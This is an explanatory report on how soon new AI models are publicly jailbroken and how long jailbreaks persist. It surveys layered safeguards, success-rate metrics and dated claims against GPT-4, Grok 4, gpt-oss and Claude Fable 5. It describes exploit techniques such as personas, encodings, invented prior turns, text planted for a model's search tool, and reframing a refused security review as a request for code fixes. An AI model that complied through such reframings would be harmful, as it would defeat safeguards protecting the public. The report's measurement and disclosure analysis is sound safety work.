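# How quickly new AI models are jailbroken, and how long jailbreaks keep working

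## What counts as a jailbreak, and how are speed and persistence measured?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards should withhold. This report covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. What these models learn from very large bodies of text can help chemists and network engineers, but it can also help someone make a nerve agent or break into a company's servers. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning any measures that block misuse. Some users try to get around them for fun, for research, or to get the forbidden help. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, the safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

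People outside the AI companies often announce a jailbreak within hours or days of a model's release, and the prompts they publish circulate for months. It is hard to measure exactly how quickly jailbreaks appear or how long they circulate, because testers, journalists and people who post screenshots use the same words for different events.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, gives a formal definition of a jailbreak. The attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, transforms it into a different prompt and submits that. A human or automatic judge then compares the model's answer with the original request, and the jailbreak succeeds if the answer fulfils that request. The judge ignores the transformed prompt because the disguise may have changed the request beyond recognition. For example, if an attacker wraps a question about explosives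 in a short story and the model replies with a good story that contains no chemistry, the jailbreak has failed.

### The layers around a deployed model

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains a model further, after its initial training, to decline harmful requests. This changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The developer usually also adds a system prompt, a text that precedes every conversation and can contain safety rules.

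Classifiers, which are separate models that label text as allowed or forbidden, surround the main model. An input classifier screens the request before it reaches the main model, and an output classifier screens the answer before it reaches the user. Some developers also monitor the model's intermediate reasoning or its internal activity. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, recommends this because an attacker can ask for the answer in code or in another language, which may defeat a filter on the final text. The outermost layer is account enforcement, which means detecting and banning malicious users. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists this among the common safeguards.

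These layers change at very different speeds. A ban, a blocking rule or a new line in the system prompt can take effect within hours because it requires no training. A classifier does need training, but it is small compared with the model it protects. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) retrained an experimental one every week in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. Retraining the main model is slow and expensive, and they say the refusal training of deployed models often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. When a published prompt stops working two days after it appears, the most likely explanation is a change in an outer layer, and the model itself may be as easy to jailbreak as before.

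A claim about "the model" is therefore usually about a full set of safeguards, on a particular date and reached through a particular interface. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the exception. AISI points out that their users can switch off the outer safeguards and cheaply remove the refusal training. The developer also cannot patch copies it does not host.

### Exploit and payload

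Most jailbreak prompts have two parts, which Piet and colleagues call the exploit (the wording that gets past the safeguards) and the payload (the harmful request itself). Their clearest examples come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on prompts in 2023, including the DAN ("Do Anything Now") family. A typical entry ended in a blank for the user's own question. The researchers collected 76 distinct exploits from the site, added several hundred from forums and prompt-sharing platforms, and filled the blanks with more than 3,900 different payloads without having to tailor the exploits to them.

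A reusable exploit lets a person get answers to many questions rather than just one, which any serious weapons or hacking project would need. They can also share it with people who could never have written it. Many prompts described as jailbreaks are not reusable in this way. Of 2,674 supposed jailbreak prompts that Piet and colleagues took from an existing collection, 866 were reusable exploits without a payload. A large share of the rest were long role-play stories, each written to extract one kind of explicit content.

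Timm and colleagues catalogue 67 building blocks for exploits, most of them from public sources. They include personas, encodings, follow-up questions, invented earlier turns in which the model has already complied, and formats that embed the request in a document with gaps to fill. An attacker combines several, so the payload may sit in the middle of the exploit instead of after a block of text at the top of the prompt. The exploit and the payload are still distinct as long as the attacker can swap one request for another.

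### Two meanings of "universal"

Researchers call a reusable exploit a universal jailbreak, and they do so in two senses. For Piet and colleagues, as for AISI, the term covers any attack that works across a range of harmful requests. FAR.AI sets a numerical bar. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a "reusable key" that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemistry or cyber. The full test has 72 requests per domain, so the bar lies at 54. (The technical report has "greater than 75%" in one passage and "at least 75%" in another, a difference that matters only to a jailbreak scoring exactly 54.)

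An exploit that gets answers to 40 of the 72 requests is universal in the loose sense, but FAR.AI would not count it. A determined person may therefore still be able to misuse a model in some ways even when testers report "no universal jailbreak found." A reasonable working definition of a universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works for most harmful requests in a domain, with the threshold stated wherever a figure depends on it.

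Universality describes the range of requests an attack works on. Transfer is whether the attack also works on a model other than the one it was made for, and an attack can have either property without the other.

### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that yield the forbidden content, as judged by a stated judge and criterion. The non-refusal rate is the share of attempts that the model does not refuse, whether or not the answer is harmful. Suppose a tester submits 100 disguised requests. The model refuses 20, restates or translates the request in 50, offers encyclopedia-level generalities in 24, and gives usable instructions in 6. The non-refusal rate is 80% and the ASR is 6%, but either figure could appear in a headline as "the success rate".

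Real gaps between scoring methods can be wider. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong and sent them to three small open-weight models. The attack scored 96.0% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7%, or 4 cases out of 150, when a second language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. One reason for the gap is that some answers only translated the request back into English, which is not a jailbreak. For one of the three models, this was true of 31 of the 50 answers that the researchers reviewed. The 2.7% is uncertain because they did not check the grading model against human labels.

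Better judges also make errors. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a classifier that looks for harmful content can flag an insult that doesn't answer the request and miss a dangerous answer written in neutral prose. FAR.AI required an answer to pass three automatic tests: compliance with the request, relevance to it, and the presence of specific harmful elements. None of these tests checks whether the instructions are correct. On 600 human-labelled examples, FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so FAR.AI's counts are probably too low.

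An ASR also depends on which requests are tested. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) disputes an earlier finding of more than 80% success on requests about political activities, arguing that such test sets contain prompts labeled "harmful" that are not. An ASR should be compared with a baseline, which is how often the model answers the same requests without a jailbreak. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, that baseline was already 24% under the stricter grading for Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model.

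The ASR also depends on how many times each request is tried. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail nine times and work on the tenth. Many studies count a request as broken if any of K attempts succeeds, so their ASR is a share of requests rather than of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 90 attempts raise this chance to about 60%, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

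### Three measures of speed

Jailbreak speed can be measured in three ways. The time to first public jailbreak is the calendar time from a model's public release to the first public claim of a jailbreak. The time to jailbreak is the working time testers spend before they find a jailbreak of a stated kind. The third measure is the number of attempts, or what those attempts cost. The three measures can differ widely.

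If a company releases a model at 9 a.m. and by 1 p.m. someone has posted a screenshot of it writing a phishing email it should have refused to write, the model was jailbroken in four hours, measured in calendar time.

A government team had access to the same model before launch. One of its experts built a universal jailbreak for biology questions in seven hours of work spread over three days. The model's time to jailbreak is therefore seven hours, all of them before the calendar measure began.

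A third group automatically tests 1,500 combinations of known techniques on the model and finds no universal jailbreak. The group can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 500 such combinations work (a calculation known as the rule of three). An attacker who draws from the same pool should therefore expect to test at least 500 before finding one that works. If each test costs $28 in usage fees, the group will report a cost of more than $14,000. Timm and colleagues use similar reasoning but correct for near-duplicate attacks and cheap preliminary screening. Their figure of roughly $14,000 for the two best-defended models is also a lower bound, because nobody found a jailbreak at that price.

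All three results are true of the same model, but they can't be converted into a common measure. The four hours may include attempts by ten thousand users, or five minutes of work by one person who reused an exploit from the previous model. The seven hours exclude the years the expert spent learning the skill, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its testers. The $14,000 excludes wages and assumes that the attacker already has the testing software. It also covers only the techniques in the pool, and FAR.AI deliberately excluded attacks that adapt step by step to the target's answers, which can be the most effective ones against strong defences. The three parties also had different goals, since one wanted a single bad answer and the others wanted a jailbreak that worked across a whole domain.

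Different factors also affect each measure. More people try to jailbreak a famous model on its first day, which shortens the calendar time to a jailbreak even if the model's safeguards are no worse. If the developer halves its usage fees, the cost of a jailbreak also halves.

### Three senses of persistence

How long a jailbreak lasts is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean only how long the prompt stays online. Almost every jailbreak persists in that sense. For example, nobody maintains JailbreakChat any more, but Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of it from 2023.

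A prompt may also keep working against a snapshot, a dated version of a model that the developer offers through its API. Snapshots are convenient for research because their weights do not change. However, the developer can put a new classifier in front of an old snapshot, which can make the prompt fail even though the model is the same.

Or the prompt may still work on the current product, where the developer may since have replaced the model, system prompt and classifiers. This is the sense that matters to most users and attackers, and old screenshots are no evidence of it. In this report, persistence means how long a published jailbreak keeps working in either of the last two senses, and a claim about it has to name the target and the date of the test.

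A prompt's exact wording can also stop working while the weakness it exploits remains. Timm and colleagues expect verbatim public prompts to lose effect because companies patch the widely circulated ones, so they tested the underlying techniques in new wording.

Prompts usually stop working gradually. If a prompt succeeds in 60% of attempts in March and 5% in September, a tester who tries it once in September will most likely conclude that it no longer works. But by the formula above, an attacker who tries it 20 times that month has a 64% chance of at least one success.

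### When nobody reports a jailbreak

Another weakness of calendar time is that it depends on finders making their jailbreaks public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that many finders never do. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even after a fix. (Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 has no such agreement.) Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received an automated reply. Other finders keep quiet because probing the model breaks the developer's rules of use, and a few may prefer to sell what they find.

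The two are campaigning for better reporting channels, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so they have an interest in the matter. But AISI's record also supports their view. By the time of its report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, working with the companies rather than on social media. A model with no public jailbreak a month after release may have withstood every attack, attracted few attackers, or failed a test whose results are confidential. The date of the first genuine public jailbreak is therefore only an upper limit on when the model was first broken, since others may have broken it earlier and told nobody.

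## How soon after a release does the first public jailbreak appear?

For well-known models, the first public jailbreak claim usually comes within two days of release. Of thirteen prominent releases from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026), eight have a claim with a traceable date and a named claimant, and seven of those came within two days. The evidence for these dates is poor, because most of it comes from the trade press or the people who found the jailbreaks, and hardly anyone has repeated the tests. Only one of the intervals has a recorded time of day for both the release and the claim.

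### GPT-4o: about four hours

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that works with speech and images as well as text, at around 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. VentureBeat (2024) reported that about four hours later, at 2:29 p.m., a pseudonymous user posted a prompt on the social network X that got around the model's restrictions. The user then called himself Pliny the Prompter and is now better known as Pliny the Liberator.

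Pliny probably spent less time on the jailbreak than the time between the model's release and his post. Before posting, he had to get access to the model, write or adapt the prompt and test it, and nobody recorded when he started or when the prompt first worked.

The results that VentureBeat described were mild. With the prompt, ChatGPT would write explicit song lyrics or attempt a diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray. VentureBeat wrote that anyone could reuse the prompt by pasting it into ChatGPT until OpenAI patched it. The article doesn't give the number of attempts or a success rate, and it doesn't show that the prompt would have worked for a request about nerve agents.

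In the same interview, Pliny listed GPT-4o among the easiest models to jailbreak, along with Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku. He said the hardest were products that restrict the input, for example to voice only, and products with a strict filter that wipes the whole conversation. The four-hour interval is well documented, but because GPT-4o was weakly defended, it is a poor guide to how long a better-defended model would last.

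### The other releases

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The earliest dated claim of a jailbreak is a blog post published the next day by the security firm Adversa AI, *GPT-4 Jailbreak and Hacking via RabbitHole attack, Prompt injection, Content moderation bypass* (2023). The firm says at the top of the post that it had a jailbreak "within 1 hour", but later refers to the first few hours after release. The post gives no timestamps for the tests, so it is unclear which is correct. The firm showed phishing emails and abusive text, and it changed its prompt slightly between topics.

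On 16 March Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, announced a more general jailbreak on Twitter. In the tweet, which he reprinted in his newsletter issue *Report #5* (Albert, 2023), he called it the first GPT-4 jailbreak to get around the filters "every time". His example was a set of instructions for hacking someone's computer. He credited the idea to another user, Vaibhav Kumar, and said he had only generalised it. In VentureBeat's *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch*, he said that thinking about the idea and implementing it took about a day, and that the hardest part after the initial concept was making it work for all kinds of questions. GPT-4's first public jailbreak appeared within a day of release, and the first one that its author presented as fully reusable appeared after two days.

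Three releases in the summer of 2025 were followed by such claims. xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched Grok 4 on 9 July, and NeuralTrust, a security company in Barcelona, announced a jailbreak two days later. The company's own account, *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025), gives success rates of 67% for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for a toxin. It doesn't give the number of attempts, so 30% could be three out of ten. The testers also used Grok 4 through its API with no system prompt, a configuration that is normally less protected than a finished product.

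OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August. Gülen (2025), in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*, reproduces a 6 August post by Pliny with screenshots of instructions for methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and at least three security firms said they had jailbroken it within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* (2025). NeuralTrust obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail after three messages and Tenable after four, while SPLX reported that the model failed most of more than 1,000 attack scenarios. An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that the company was continually improving its safeguards, but neither confirmed nor disputed the claims.

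The spokesperson also said that testers had spent about 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5 before launch. Comparing that figure with the one day the firms needed doesn't show that the testing was useless, because the first measures effort and the second measures calendar time. The testers also had a much larger job. They had to look for weaknesses across many kinds of harm so that OpenAI could fix them, whereas each firm needed only one bad answer on a subject of its choice.

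Reports of a jailbreak can confuse the time spent finding it with the time since the model's release, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The only account with dates is Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions* (2026), a weak source from an anonymous website. According to this account, Anthropic released the model on 6 February 2026, and five days later AIM Intelligence, a company in Seoul, announced that it had needed 30 minutes to obtain instructions for making sarin and smallpox virus. The 30 minutes is the company's own figure for its working time, but the website describes the bypass as found within half an hour of the public release. AIM Intelligence may have started testing on the first day, but the public didn't learn of the jailbreak until the announcement, so the time to first public jailbreak is five days.

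Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), Pliny claimed a jailbreak about a day later (in under 48 hours). VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) describes the output as related to cybersecurity and chemistry, and reports that Anthropic denies the output proves a real jailbreak.

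Pliny also claimed to have jailbroken Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and wrote that it had come out the day before. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that the chatbot recited obscene rap lyrics.

In the table, "none traced" means that no claim with both a date and a named claimant has surfaced. The model may still have been jailbroken.

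| Model and release | First dated claim | Interval | Who made it | Content shown | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 15 March 2023 | A day or less | Adversa AI | Phishing emails, abusive text | None traced |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024, about 10:30 a.m. Pacific | 13 May 2024, 2:29 p.m. Pacific | About 4 hours | Pliny | Explicit lyrics, X-ray diagnosis | VentureBeat describes it working, without a scored test |
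| Qwen 2.5-Max, January 2025 | The day after release | About a day | Pliny | Obscene lyrics | None traced for this model |
| Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 2 days | NeuralTrust | Molotov cocktail, methamphetamine, toxin | None traced |
| gpt-oss, 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | About a day | Pliny | Methamphetamine, Molotov cocktail, VX, malware | None traced |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Within 24 hours | A day or less | NeuralTrust, Tenable, SPLX | Molotov cocktail, bomb-making | Three separate claims, no reported cross-check |
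| Gemini 3, November 2025 | None traced | Unknown | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 6 February 2026 | About 11 February 2026 | 5 days (30 minutes of work) | AIM Intelligence | Sarin, smallpox virus | None traced |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 10 or 11 June 2026 | 1 to 2 days | Pliny | Cybersecurity, chemistry | None traced; Anthropic disputes the claim |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | None traced | Unknown | – | – | – |
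| GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September 2026 | None traced | Unknown | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | None traced | Unknown | – | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September 2026 | None traced | Unknown | – | – | – |

Because five rows are blank, the share of the 13 releases with a jailbreak claim in their first two days is uncertain. It is 54% (7 of 13) if nobody claimed a jailbreak of those five models that early, and at least 92% (12 of 13) if somebody claimed one for each but the claims are hard to trace. The 13 releases are also not a random sample, because they include famous models and models already associated with a jailbreak story.

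The release dates of the newest models are becoming less definite. According to its launch announcement, OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the coming days. 9to5Google reported that Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon. If most people who jailbreak models can't yet use a new one, the first days after its launch provide little evidence about its safeguards.

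### Old techniques on new models

The intervals are short mainly because the techniques are older than the models. Albert writes that Kumar had tried to contact OpenAI about their shared idea weeks before the tweet, and therefore before GPT-4 was public. Adversa AI combined new tricks with others it had already demonstrated on ChatGPT. SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* (2025) notes that one of the two methods NeuralTrust used on Grok 4 had been public since 23 June, sixteen days before the launch. NeuralTrust used the same method on GPT-5 a month later. According to Gülen, Pliny's prompt for the gpt-oss models followed the same basic approach as his prompts for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

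Pliny's claimed jailbreak of Qwen is the most extreme case of preparation before a release. He said that he had planted text on the internet months earlier and that the model's search tool then retrieved it. If so, he did most of the work before the model existed, and the one-day interval covers little more than the time he took to test the jailbreak.

Jailbreakers still have to adapt known techniques to new models. Adversa AI first tried the latest version of the DAN prompt on GPT-4, and it failed, though it had worked very well on GPT-3.5. Albert told VentureBeat that fewer than 10% of the jailbreaks he had catalogued for earlier models still worked, which prompted him to look for a new one. Pliny said of gpt-oss that it "took some tweakin!" The first-claim interval is therefore mostly the time a practised person needs to adapt a known technique and write it up. These intervals can't be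 used to estimate how long it would take to jailbreak a model immune to this whole family of techniques.

### Who makes the claims

Pliny accounts for four of the eight dated claims. He is anonymous, and told VentureBeat in May 2024 that he had started about nine months earlier, with no previous jailbreaking experience. VentureBeat dates the founding of his online community to May 2023, about three months before he says he started. He says he intensely dislikes being told that he can't do something, regards each jailbreak as a personal victory over well-funded researchers, and considers content filters largely futile. He also believes that publishing jailbreaks is a public service, because developers can only fix flaws they know about. Infobae, citing *Time*, reports that he began to publish after several companies ignored his private warnings.

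Pliny's prompts are available in L1B3RT4S, a public collection of reusable exploits for models from many developers, on the code-sharing site GitHub. More than 10,000 users had bookmarked it by August 2025, according to Gülen. When the website Failure First tested prompts from the collection, it used the same payload in each, a question about picking locks, so that differences in the results would come from the exploits. Pliny also runs a chat server on Discord where members develop jailbreaks together. It has more than 20,000 members, according to Infobae.

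He has a financial interest in his reputation for breaking every new model within hours. In 2024 he was earning money from contract work that included testing models for weaknesses, and Infobae reports that he has since received funding from the investor Marc Andreessen and worked with OpenAI on its safeguards. He doesn't always take the money on offer, though. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it also launched a $500,000 contest for finding risks in them, and Gülen points out that Pliny's public post probably hurt his eligibility.

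Before Pliny, people shared jailbreaks on Reddit and other forums, where Albert gathered prompts for JailbreakChat, which he created (Fortune, 2023). He compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game. Vice described a community that stress-tested each new GPT model, partly to protest OpenAI's growing secrecy. Albert's reasons included wanting to involve people outside the AI world, and he argued that a thousand people writing jailbreaks would find many more new methods than ten researchers in a laboratory. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar point when he called "democratized red teaming" one reason the company releases its models.

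Even people with no product to sell can gain attention by publishing a jailbreak early. Albert's tweet drew over 1.4 million views, and his newsletter gained 1,304 subscribers that week, roughly half of the just over 2,500 he reported to VentureBeat. A jailbreak of a model that had been out for two months probably wouldn't have drawn as much attention.

Security firms have a more direct interest. In its account of the Grok 4 jailbreak, NeuralTrust recommends two of its own products as the remedy and offers a free trial of one partway through explaining the attack. Adversa AI's post ends with an advertisement for its testing platform. SPLX, which also sells AI security, said that GPT-5 without further protection was "nearly unusable" for companies, according to SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise*.

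SPLX's results for GPT-5 show how much such a verdict depends on the configuration tested. With no system prompt, the model scored 2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety on the company's scale. With a basic safety prompt, it scored 43.4% and 57.1%, which SPLX still considered inadequate, perhaps rightly. But a headline about "GPT-5" based on the first pair of scores describes a configuration that few ordinary users encounter.

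The firms' claims may still be true. Security companies have expertise and a reputation to lose, and AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so skilled outsiders can probably find some jailbreak quickly. Commercial interest is more likely to affect which results a firm publishes, which configuration it attacks and how dramatically it describes the speed. For instance, Pignati writes that breaking Grok 4 took "just 48 hours", but that is the time between the launch and the announcement, and the testing could have taken two hours or forty. He also attributes the same 73% figure to NeuralTrust's own data in one place and to the research company Gartner in another.

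### Why the dates can mislead

How soon the first public jailbreak appears depends heavily on how many people are trying, because only the fastest success counts. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a jailbreak in any given hour. (The number is invented, and real attackers differ greatly in skill.) If N people work independently, the chance that at least one of them has succeeded after t hours is 1 − 0.999^(N×t). With ten people, this chance reaches one half after about 69 hours. With a thousand, it does so after about 42 minutes, even though the model is equally hard to jailbreak. An obscure model may therefore go for weeks without a jailbreak announcement because few people are interested in jailbreaking it.

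People also don't announce their failures. Somebody who fails to jailbreak a new model has nothing to post, and a security firm has little reason to advertise that its methods didn't work. The press rarely reports that a model still hasn't been jailbroken. The public record therefore contains successes without the number of attempts behind them. Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They count those patients as having survived at least that long instead of dropping them from the average. The same method would work for jailbreaks if somebody kept a register of releases, checked each model on fixed days, and recorded who had tried to jailbreak it and how hard. Without such a register, an average over the eight dated intervals would understate how long the first jailbreak takes to appear.

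The content that people show first is usually the easiest to get. Pliny demonstrated his GPT-4o and Qwen jailbreaks with song lyrics. Two of the three firms that attacked GPT-5 chose instructions for a Molotov cocktail, which SecurityWeek calls a common test to prove a jailbreak. The test is convenient because the request is clearly forbidden and journalists can instantly recognise the result, but the information is old and easy to find. Developers also don't defend all subjects equally. Infobae describes classifiers on Fable 5 that screen specifically for cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and pass suspicious requests to a different model. An exploit that gets a model to write obscene lyrics may never have had to get past such a classifier.

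This bias should not be overstated, since two claimants went straight to weapons: Pliny with VX on gpt-oss, and AIM Intelligence with sarin and smallpox on Opus 4.6. However, the gpt-oss models are open-weight, so a user who runs them on his own computer faces no safeguard except their refusal training. Neither claim came with a published assessment by a chemist or biologist of whether the instructions would work. The first-claim dates give almost no evidence of how soon after a release someone first obtains dangerous and correct instructions for a weapon.

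The dates contain errors, some larger than the intervals they are used to measure. Gülen's article dates the release of the gpt-oss models to 7 August 2025, one day after the jailbreak post it reproduces. VentureBeat's headline puts Albert's GPT-4 jailbreak one day after launch, though he tweeted it two days after. Pignati's comparison of Grok 4 with GPT-4o dates the latter's launch to March 2024, two months too early. Original posts can also be ambiguous. Albert's newsletter reprints his tweet, marked 10:04 p.m., and Brockman's comment, marked 6:19 p.m. on the same day, but gives no time zone for either, so it isn't certain which came first. An interval calculated from two calendar dates could easily be off by a day, which is a serious error when the whole interval is one or two days.

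### The technique that Pliny withheld

On 24 July 2026 Pliny announced that he had a universal technique and was withholding it. While it remains secret, outsiders can't verify the claim or tell whether the technique would meet FAR.AI's bar for a universal jailbreak or is universal only in a looser sense. As of early October 2026, no release of the technique, outside test or reply from a developer had surfaced.

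Withholding a jailbreak makes the apparent interval longer without making any model safer. Suppose Pliny uses the technique to jailbreak a model within hours of its release but posts nothing, and ten days later somebody else publishes a weaker jailbreak. The recorded interval is then ten days, when it would have been a few hours if Pliny had posted his result promptly, as he used to. The effect could be large because so much of the record depends on him. He made the first dated claim for four models in the table, and if he had kept quiet, their intervals would all be longer or unknown.

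It makes sense to count a claim as a public jailbreak only if it names a particular model and includes at least some of the output. Most of the dated claims meet this standard, but a bare announcement that someone can break every model doesn't. Counting such an announcement would make the measure useless, because it would also cover every future model, and the time to first public jailbreak would be zero from then on.

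GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, three of the five models without a traced jailbreak claim, came out after 24 July. Better safeguards could explain the lack of claims, but so could restricted access, thin press coverage or the silence of the person who used to make such claims most often. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

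## What does a public jailbreak claim prove?

Within three days of Claude Fable 5's release, two parties claimed to have got around its safeguards. Pliny posted his claim on X. Researchers at Amazon described theirs in a report that reached the US government, which then restricted access to the model. Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's method worked but called the result minor. In response to this disagreement about what the output proved, AI companies drafted common scales for grading jailbreaks.

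### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards on Fable 5 prevent its users from accessing the same ability.

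Pliny made his claim the next day. It is unclear from press accounts whether he posted on 10 or 11 June, but a reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, links to what the reader calls the official post. X derives a post's ID from the time of posting, and this post's ID corresponds to about 6:27 p.m. UTC on 10 June. According to VPN Central, Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to generate dangerous content. The site also notes that talking a model out of a refusal is different from defeating a separate classifier.

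Amazon's finding concerned software security. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. In a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws and new programs in which the researchers had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

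According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the script stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m.

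The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier on 1 July, just over 18 days after Willison lost access. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

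### Serious, minor, or no jailbreak at all

US officials treated the bypass as a threat to national security. By Anthropic's account, their letter didn't specify the concern, and at first they described their evidence only verbally. Still, Anthropic's own description of its models gives them a reasonable case. If Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's skill behind its classifiers, a gap in those classifiers could expose abilities that no other public model has. The request that got through was also an ordinary one that any programmer might make. Three days after launch, officials could hardly have known how far the gap extended.

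Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed nothing new. It tested weaker models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found them. All eight models it tried on the single exploit demonstration could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also said that thousands of hours of testing before launch by its own staff, private organisations, AISI and the US government had produced no universal jailbreak.

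Anthropic added that if every model were recalled over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially halt across the industry. AISI's results support this, since it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But the argument assumes the government would apply the same standard to every model. The government could apply a stricter one only to models as capable as Mythos 5, since a small gap in their safeguards could matter more.

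Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that there had been any bypass. In her view, the model did what a defender needs when it found flaws, fixed them and helped to test the repairs. She argued that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. The new classifier raised more false alarms in coding and debugging, which suggests that she was at least partly right.

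Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the flaws that Amazon's researchers used, but it is less useful for judging the technique. If the researchers had also tested Fable 5 on twenty flaws that no weaker model can find, and the same technique had uncovered most of them, the jailbreak would have been serious even though its first results were trivial. Anthropic says the technique exposed no cyber abilities unique to Mythos, but it reports no test of this kind.

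Two details also fit poorly with Anthropic's first account. On 12 June it said the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were already known, but Moussouris says the researchers had planted some of them in new code. A known flaw may appear in a model's training data, whereas the model has to find a newly planted one itself. The 12 June statement also doesn't mention the exploit code, and Anthropic later listed exploit development among the activities it expects Fable 5's safeguards to block. The model therefore arguably gave at least one answer that its safeguards should have blocked, which makes the technique a jailbreak even if the answer was of little use to an attacker.

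On the evidence available, Anthropic's word "minor" fits the output that Amazon's researchers obtained. The fix also supports this description, because Fable 5 now passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws according to Anthropic's own tests. It is still unknown how much more the technique could have extracted from Fable 5.

### Who vouches for what

Most of the detailed record comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in restoring its product. Its statements are the source for the launch, the time and terms of the directive, the tests on weaker models and the 99% figure. Willison's log independently confirms when the model stopped working. Moussouris supports Anthropic's description of the technique and says the company didn't pay her, but Anthropic chose to show her the report. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and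 Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, but this is the company's summary of CAISI's view.

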